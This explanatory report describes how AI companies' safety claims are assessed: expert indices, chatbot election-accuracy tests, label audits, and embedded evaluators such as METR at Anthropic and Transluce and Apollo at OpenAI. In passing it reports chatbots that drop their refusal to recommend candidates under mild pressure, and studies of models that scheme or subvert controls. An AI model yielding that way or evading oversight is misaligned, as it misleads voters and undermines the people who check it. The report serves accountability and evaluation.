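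This reply is convincing about whether a safeguard exists. Anthropic disclosed that it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and it is hard to see how that fact alone would help a thief. But this shows only that companies could have said more, and a low score still isn't evidence that they left their weights unprotected. IBM and Nvidia sell customers protection against insider threats. Both got a zero because they didn't clearly disclose that they use it for their own models, though it would be surprising if neither used it.

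Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the zeros on bug bounties, because a company that wants strangers to report flaws has to tell them where to send the reports and what it will pay. Eight companies have no public evidence of a bounty that covers AI, probably because most of them don't have one. So the 34 percent for third-party reporting, despite its problems with "or", is better evidence of what companies do than the 17 percent for model weights.

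A "yes" can also mislead. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The article also reports that OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points and wrote that it had expanded the programme to include such problems. The terms may have changed between the two checks, or Transformer and Wang's team may have interpreted them differently. A saved, dated copy of the terms would show which explanation is right.

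### Letter grades from a panel of experts

Yes-or-no questions can't distinguish an excellent programme from one that barely qualifies. The AI Safety Index uses grades instead. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. The panel worked from public material, including news articles, and from the companies' answers to a survey.

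The institute converts the panel's grades into a score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
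| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02 points, so its drop from C+ may reflect a very small change. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, although their scores differ by 0.27 points. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 points over Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything.

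Four companies appear in both the index and the study of the White House commitments, in a similar order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in both, with Meta behind. But OpenAI scored 83 percent in the study, while the panel gave it only a C. The two assessments are a year and a half apart and measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether OpenAI had published evidence of doing what it promised, and the panel judged how responsibly it was behaving.

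The panel can therefore consider things that a yes-or-no grid misses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still had published safety frameworks after weakening their pledges to pause development, so each would get a "yes" for having one. Reviewers could mark them down for "moving goalposts", and they gave the four frameworks grades from B- to C-. They were harsher on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had already received some of the worst possible grades in this area the previous December.

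The same freedom makes the index a poor test of whether a company kept its word. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", but the eight White House commitments contain no promise to stay out of military work. DeepSeek signed neither those commitments nor the Seoul ones, so its F can't mean that it broke them. The institute also says it wants the index to put pressure on companies' reputations, which is a legitimate aim but different from an auditor's. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

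An assessor with enough time can use both methods, starting with yes-or-no indicators to establish which promises have public evidence behind them. A small panel then grades the quality of the work on only those promises, and the assessor publishes each reviewer's grade as well as the average. For third-party reporting, Google would get a "yes" for extending its bounty to generative AI, and the panel could then decide how highly to grade that if the bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks.

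## Testing the products instead of reading the report

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims by using its product. In the autumn of 2026 the Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, put real voters' questions to seven AI chatbots and search tools for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by NPR on 2 November, the day before the American midterm elections. About 14 percent of October's answers on the practicalities of voting were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9 percent of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

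Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. For one Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

These errors don't show that any company broke the AI Elections Accord, which covered only 2024 and left out chatbots' written answers. They are evidence about what the companies claim for their own products, and a tester needs to know which of those claims is on trial. A fair test goes like this:

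1. Choose one claim and copy its exact words.
2. Write test cases that a real user might plausibly produce.
3. Use the same interface as the public.
4. Decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results.
5. Repeat the test, with the same cases and with new ones.
6. Publish the cases, the dates and the results.
7. Ask the company to respond, and print what it says.

### The claim and the test cases

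The same chatbot can do well on one election claim and badly on another. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a June 2026 test of six models by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation. Its researchers wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and asked them in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Five questions per state contained a false or misleading claim about elections. In English, the models rejected the claim in 91 percent of their 300 answers to these questions and accepted it in only four. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), every chatbot corrected reporters who asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

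The other 15 questions for each state were ordinary ones about how to vote, and 29 percent of the English answers to those were incomplete, outdated or wrong. There is therefore good evidence for a company's claim that its chatbot corrects election falsehoods, but much weaker evidence for a claim that voters can rely on it for instructions.

Some claims cover only what a company puts into a product, not the quality of its output. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicised partnerships that supply their chatbots with trusted election information. The Washington Post then asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every American county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and the chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district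 48 percent of the time. The partnerships may be as the companies described them, but they weren't enough to make the guides reliable.

The wording of a question can change the result. Utah asks people who vote by post to write four digits of an identity number on the ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about postal voting, which produced 36 answers. Nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that a ballot without them could still count. A tester who asked only the direct question would have thought the models knew the rule well.

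Error rates also depend on which elections a test covers. ISD picked its ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates it found are probably higher than the national average. Companies may also prepare less for smaller elections. Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, reports that the think tank Demos got misinformation in response to 34 percent of its questions about three Scottish constituencies in 2026, including wrong election dates.

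### The interface the public uses

Anthropic objected to the October results. Its spokesperson, Michael Aciman, told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers had done part of their work through an API, which lets developers' programs send questions directly to the model. Innovating for the Public Good answered that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

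The reply answers the objection if the comparison covered enough of the same questions. But the comparison was internal, and the testers would make a stronger case by publishing the paired answers. ISD's study has the same weakness. Its researchers questioned five of the six models through an API but typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand, and they warn that Meta's results aren't directly comparable with the others.

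How much the choice of interface matters depends on the claim being tested. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by an American group that works to protect elections, notes that Claude shows people who ask about elections a banner for TurboVote, a non-partisan voter service. The banner is separate from the generated answer, so a tester using the API would not see it and might wrongly conclude that Claude doesn't refer users to a reliable source.

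In January 2024, OpenAI pledged to direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that none of the answers it collected from OpenAI's GPT-4 mentioned the site. The answers came from a 2024 session at which about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models. The organisers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that they had used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. If OpenAI had built the referral into ChatGPT but not into the underlying model, this test would have missed it.

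Some of the other answers from that session are hard to attribute to the interface. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, and it included the name of a service for doing so. As PBS reported, the service does not exist.

When States United tested the free public version of ChatGPT in early 2026, 39.4 percent of the answers mentioned a state's official election site. For questions about the nearest polling place, the figure was 88.2 percent, probably because ChatGPT can't look up a voter's address and has to send people elsewhere. This test is much better evidence of what voters see, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its 2024 pledge, because the researchers counted links to and mentions of state sites and the pledge was about a different site.

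### What counts as a wrong answer

Testers can get very different results from the same answers by changing what counts as a failure. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives two results for the election questions, and one is two and a half times the other.

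| Testers | What counted as a failure | Election answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English questions | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English questions | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
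| States United, second round | Any checkable claim wrong | 0% |

The tests also differed in their questions, models and dates, so the rule explains only part of the variation in results between testers. But in the ISD study, it explains the whole difference between 12 and 29 percent.

Testers should grade incomplete answers according to what the company claims about its chatbot. ISD counted an answer as incomplete when its core was right but a voter who followed it could still have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or get turned away. Failing such answers is sensible if the company claims to tell voters what they need to know, but too strict if it claims only that the chatbot is accurate.

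Testers also need a dated answer key written from official sources. ISD's researchers wrote one before grading any answers. This mattered in Arizona, where voters in 2026 had five calendar days after the election to fix a signature that officials couldn't verify. Five of the six models gave the older deadline of five business days in at least some answers. A state law had replaced that deadline for elections from 2024 to 2026, so a tester who reused an answer key from 2022 would have marked the outdated answer correct.

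### How many tries are enough

Suppose a tester posts 500 AI-made images and the platform labels 30 percent of them. Another 500 images would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95 percent confidence, is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the share labelled and *n* is the number of posts. Here it gives 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 500), or 4.0 percentage points, so the platform's true rate is probably between 26 and 34 percent. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges worked out this way would contain the true rate.

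Smaller tests leave much more doubt. In the earlier example of Tern Audio, a university team copied the voices of 31 out of 50 candidates, or 62 percent, give or take 13 points. The team can safely say that Tern's safeguards often fail, but it would need more tries to show that they fail more often than a competitor's.

Rankings are unreliable when scores are close. In the ISD study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 89 percent of the ordinary English questions accurately and completely, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84 percent. With 150 questions per model, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 8 points, so the test doesn't show which of the two models is better. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 64 percent, too far behind both for chance to be a plausible explanation.

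The formula assumes that each try adds new information. If a tester asks 50 questions ten times each, and the chatbot always answers a given question the same way, the 500 answers provide only as much information as 50. The margin of error is then about 13 points instead of 4.

Repeating questions is still worthwhile, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. ISD asked each question once, and its researchers describe the results as a snapshot. Anthropic tested whether Claude searches the web when people ask about elections, using over 200 prompts in three variations each. An outsider could run a similar test on the public version of Claude. Researchers at MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day from July 2024 until the November election. They collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). Few assessors could afford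 that, but even a weekly run of 100 questions would show whether a product got better or worse as polling day approached.

A chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes can still get a perfect score on a test. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, it has more than a one-in-three chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly. If it is wrong 3 percent of the time, the chance is 0.97 to the 100th power, or 4.8 percent. So after zero failures in 100 tries, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3 percent. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries.

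States United found no factual errors in the 402 answers it collected in its second round, which by this shortcut puts the limit at about 0.75 percent. But Google changed its AI search results during the study, and at least 79 of the 402 answers were only a list of links under a nine-word introduction, with no date or rule to get wrong. Without those 79 answers the limit rises to 0.9 percent, and it is somewhat higher still because more of Google's answers had the same format. If a million voters asked a chatbot with an error rate of 0.9 percent, 9,000 of them would get a wrong answer.

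The group's first round, in autumn 2025, had found errors in 6.9 percent of Google's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's. The products probably improved, since a fall that large is unlikely to be luck. But the second round covered three states instead of six and used different questions, so comparing the two rounds can't show how much they improved.

### Labels on AI-made posts

Large platforms have promised to label AI-made images and videos, often by reading the C2PA records that image generators attach. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this promise in October 2025. Over three weeks, its reporters published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 32.8 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Google and Meta often failed to label content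 from their own generators. TikTok labelled only the AI-made videos from its in-app tool.

That margin accounts only for random variation. The reporters chose which generators to use and how many posts to make with each, and a different mix could have moved the total by far more than 4 points.

Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 percent, and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October. Pinterest had risen from 55 percent, but if each of its scores comes from roughly 100 posts, chance could just barely explain a 12-point rise.

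A platform's score also depends on whether other companies' generators attach records for it to read. The audit found that Meta's generator did not seem to attach C2PA records, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the group that promotes them. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. If a test uses the three generators equally, a platform that labels everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta will score 67 percent, the same as LinkedIn and Pinterest. Those two platforms may have been reading every record they received. An assessor should therefore check each file for a record before posting it, and report separately on whether the generator attached a record and whether the platform read it.

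In August 2026, Indicator tested the tools AI companies offer for recognising their own output, tools that new laws had begun to require. It found no dedicated public detector at seven of the thirteen companies it looked at. Of the other six companies' detectors, only one recognised every image from its own company's generator. That is a strict standard, since a detector that missed one image in 50 would fail it, as would one that missed half.

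Testers can start by checking whether an image generator will make a deceptive image at all. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to get several generators to produce misleading election images. Midjourney performed worst, according to an article republished by TechYes. But Midjourney had not signed the Elections Accord, so its result is no evidence about whether the signatories kept their word.

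### Campaign videos in the 2026 midterms

Researchers can also examine what real users have published. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October 2026. More than 70 percent of them had no AI disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

This figure describes what campaigns did, so it isn't a failure rate for platforms. No single rule required all 220 videos to carry a disclosure. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. The Elections Accord had expired, and the campaigns had never signed it.

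Platform rules applied only to videos that ran on those platforms. According to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells advertising videos, Meta began detecting ads made with other companies' AI tools in June, and Google added AI disclosures to ads on Search, YouTube and Discover in July. Those steps could have put a label next to some of the later videos, but not on an ad shown on television. The Wesleyan figure also concerns what the videos contained, which doesn't include a label that a platform placed beside them.

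A missing disclosure matters more in some videos than in others. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, such as a handshake. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas showed an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivering a monologue Talarico never gave. Videos like Paxton's are much closer to what the Elections Accord was about, and an assessor should count them separately.

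The 220 videos aren't a random sample either, so the margin-of-error formula doesn't apply to them. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) called its September total of 164 ads a minimum. Researchers can easily spot a video that discloses its use of AI but may miss a realistic one that doesn't, so the true share without disclosure could be higher than the measured share.

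To test one platform this way, an assessor could take the videos that show a real candidate saying things the candidate never said, and find the ones that ran as ads on that platform. They would then record whether each ad carried a label and compare the result with the platform's rule on the day the ad ran.

### Publishing the cases and asking for a reply

Other people can repeat a test only if they have the questions. ISD printed its full set in English and Spanish and offers the answers and grades to researchers who ask. A company might correct only its product's answers to the published questions, so a tester who plans a second round should hold some questions back. If the product improves on the published questions but not on the others, the company probably hasn't fixed the underlying problem.

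Testers should show the company their results before publication, with enough time to check them. Indicator's first audit drew little public response. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok gave background information and did not dispute the findings, and Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI didn't reply. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved how Copilot answers election questions. The testers can check that claim by asking Copilot the same questions again.

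In 2024 AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, tested four models on German state elections. It told the companies what it had found about two elections held on 1 September, then tested the models on a third, held on 22 September. Microsoft's answers had changed and the other companies' had not.

A company's reply can also show that it and the tester are talking about different things. NPR ran its own test alongside the one by Innovating for the Public Good, with reporters posing as liberal, independent and conservative voters in New York and asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including the words "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters a list of candidates to consider, but none gave one to the independent.

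OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most people use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01 percent of a sample of American conversations with Claude, and that Claude's lists answered the criteria in the prompts. These are fair points about how often voters receive such lists, which an experiment with three invented voters can't measure. But they don't rebut the charge that the chatbots stop refusing under mild pressure. If a company claims that its chatbot won't recommend candidates, a few successful attempts to get a recommendation are enough to support that charge.

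### What a user can't test

A tester with an ordinary account can use only what the company has released. They can't find out how well the company protects its model weights, whether its staff tested a model properly before release, or how its most advanced unreleased models behave. A tester can't check security by trying to steal the weights, and most of the other evidence is in records and systems that only the company can open.

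Some tests would also do harm. To find out whether a platform removes a fake recording of an official announcing the wrong election date, a tester would have to post one where voters might hear it. The tester could use an invented official in an invented town, but a platform that looks for the faces and voices of real candidates might treat that recording differently.

For the same reasons, outsiders mostly can't check compliance with the White House accord of September 2026 by testing products. An outsider can ask a public model to break into their own practice computer, and if it succeeds, that is evidence of a weak control. A refusal would reveal little about how the company monitors its models in training. Testing the product also reveals nothing about the checking team, the auditor's contract or the board committee.

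## Checking claims from inside the company

An assessor with access to a company's records and staff can check claims that an ordinary user of its products can't. When Tern Audio announces that it closed 412 accounts for faking election candidates, an assessor inside the company can pick 60 of the closures at random and read the records behind each one. If 57 of them involved a candidate's voice, the true figure is probably around 390.

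The assessor can also start with the records and work back to the claim. Suppose customers made a million recordings in October. The assessor listens to 2,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds six fakes of candidates that Tern had missed. That suggests Tern missed about 3,000 fakes that month, with a range of 1,100 to 6,500 allowing for chance. Tern's announcement was roughly accurate, but it left out the missed fakes, which were the larger part of the problem.

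Both checks fail if Tern picks the sample, because it can choose 60 cases with no problems. They also fail if Tern's records are incomplete and the assessor can't compare them with a second source, such as billing data or interviews with moderators.

An AI developer's most useful records often concern models the public has never seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most of its employees could start using them. A company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it at all, so someone who tracks only product launches would date that progress too late or miss it.

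### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own assessors. Neither METR nor Transluce, a non-profit research lab now working inside OpenAI, takes a fee for the work described here. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

An unpaid assessor avoids one source of pressure but can still depend on a company for access. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and uses the access and free computing they provide in its wider research. If it offended several of them, much of its work would become harder.

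Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This test leaves out personal ties, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) considers disqualifying. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

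Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its most critical findings about Anthropic. Those findings are good evidence that METR will contradict a company that gives it access, but they don't resolve the point about access. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove examiners because it dislikes their report.

Financial auditors take fees from the companies they audit, so a fee alone doesn't show whether an assessor is independent. Auditors must follow rules about shareholdings, family ties and other business with the client, and in many countries a regulator inspects their work. AI assessors have mostly written their own rules. Under one proposal, companies would pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, which would at least stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

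Auditors also worry about self-review, where someone checks work they helped to produce. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a mild version of this problem at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work in which the two organisations stress-tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, the covert pursuit of aims a model's developers didn't intend. Apollo was looking for weaknesses in those methods, so the conflict seems small, but readers should know about it.

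### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic's terms with METR changed a good deal during 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. They saw only the internal version of the risk report.

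On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR's team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can still require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) confirms that it can no longer veto what METR publishes. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

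OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has a separate agreed scope. They publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon an assessor can take a job at the company.

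Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these agreements, so it is the best one to compare with METR's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2026 | Early December 2026, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
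| Access | Internal tools and information, on terms close to an employee's | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; their raw written reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Company veto over the report | None | None |
| What the company can keep out | Sensitive information, by redaction | Intellectual property and other non-public information, by redaction; all results on internal-only models |
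| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who comes in, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use them to keep out its sharpest critic, so an assessor in this position should publish how many of its employees the company turned down.

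If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so at least one group outside management can see whether OpenAI removed something embarrassing. However, the committee still belongs to the organisation under review.

The most serious restriction may be that Transluce will be allowed to examine internal-only models but not to publish what it finds. A company's most capable models are often the ones it hasn't released. The rule would have badly damaged METR's work at Anthropic, where the scores of unreleased models were among the strongest public evidence that progress had sped up.

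### Promised access and actual access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic and give embedded evaluators employee-level access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that many safety researchers said the same of the whole programme.

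An assessor should list Altman's pledge of employee-level access separately from the White House accord. The accord asks each company only to "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI presents the pilots as a way of keeping that promise, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Altman's pledge is "partly done" at best. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the details aren't final.

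Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Six Apollo staff were to spend four months looking at four questions:

- whether training rewards models for subverting controls
- whether tests can bring such behaviour out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI now interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

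It is too early to say who is right, and Apollo may get more access as the pilot continues. The two sides could largely settle the dispute by publishing the agreed scope alongside a list of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers. If Meinke's description is correct, though, Apollo probably could not answer the question about internal use. Outsiders know about the dispute partly because Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the limits of its work.

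Withholding records from an assessor weakens the assessor's conclusion. Redacting the published report doesn't change what the assessor knows, but readers then have to take the conclusion on trust. A company that offers generous access and then redacts heavily may therefore produce a well-founded report that nobody outside can check.

### METR and the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the dangers of the company's own models, including the danger that AI would speed up AI research faster than anyone could manage. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

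METR read the private version, which was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration there was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied research was moving 1.97 times as fast. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

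The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the 1.5 percent difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" might easily have imagined 1.3. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration that is meant to give early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

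METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October, and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

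Part of this rests on a combined index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

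In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

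By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although the stricter terms of that review allowed it a veto. Those reviewers had seen only one document, whereas the November team had seen training metrics and forecasts for a future model. An assessor who sees more confidential information will probably have more to leave out, so the number of redactions alone is a poor measure of how open a company is.

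### What a reader can conclude from the case

A reader can be fairly confident that the public risk report gave a milder impression than the private one, because METR saw both, Anthropic allowed it to describe the difference, and the key figures are published. Testing Claude from outside could not have established this. METR's reviews had been more than a formality before. In May, METR (2026) found that the same section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, then issued an updated review in response to changes Anthropic was planning.

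Readers can also reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress had sped up, though the exact rate is much less certain. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But outsiders can't tell how strongly the hidden evidence supports a figure of two. METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

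METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI added 0.8 and other factors added 0.2. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7 rather than doubling it. METR's October estimate is therefore compatible with the sentence Anthropic published in August. The charge that the report understated the acceleration rests on the private figures from the summer.

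The case also doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The staff who wrote the public version may have thought "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary of an estimate they considered too high. It was also debatable whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

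The assessment also provides little evidence about whether Anthropic has kept the White House accord. The accord calls for an outside auditor to check whether a company's controls work as intended, but in this assessment METR measured the speed of research. METR's tests of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents are much closer to what the accord describes.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

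METR and Transluce call their work assessment, whereas accountants who check a claim usually provide assurance, which is a stated degree of confidence based on defined checks. The main international standard for claims outside ordinary financial accounts is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It sets out two levels of assurance, and auditors use it to check claims about carbon emissions, among other things.

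| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Question staff, compare figures with one another, follow up anything odd | The same, plus test the company's controls and trace a sample of claims to the records |
| Form of the conclusion | Nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest a serious error | In the auditor's opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects |
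| On Tern's 412 closures | "We found no reason to think the figure is materially wrong" | "In our opinion, the figure is fairly stated" |
| Risk that the auditor missed a serious error | Noticeably higher | Low, but not zero |

Reasonable assurance is a higher level than limited assurance, but the names can confuse people because "reasonable" sounds modest. In a limited assurance report, the weight of the phrase "nothing came to our attention" depends heavily on how hard the auditor looked, so ISAE 3000 requires the report to summarise the work done.

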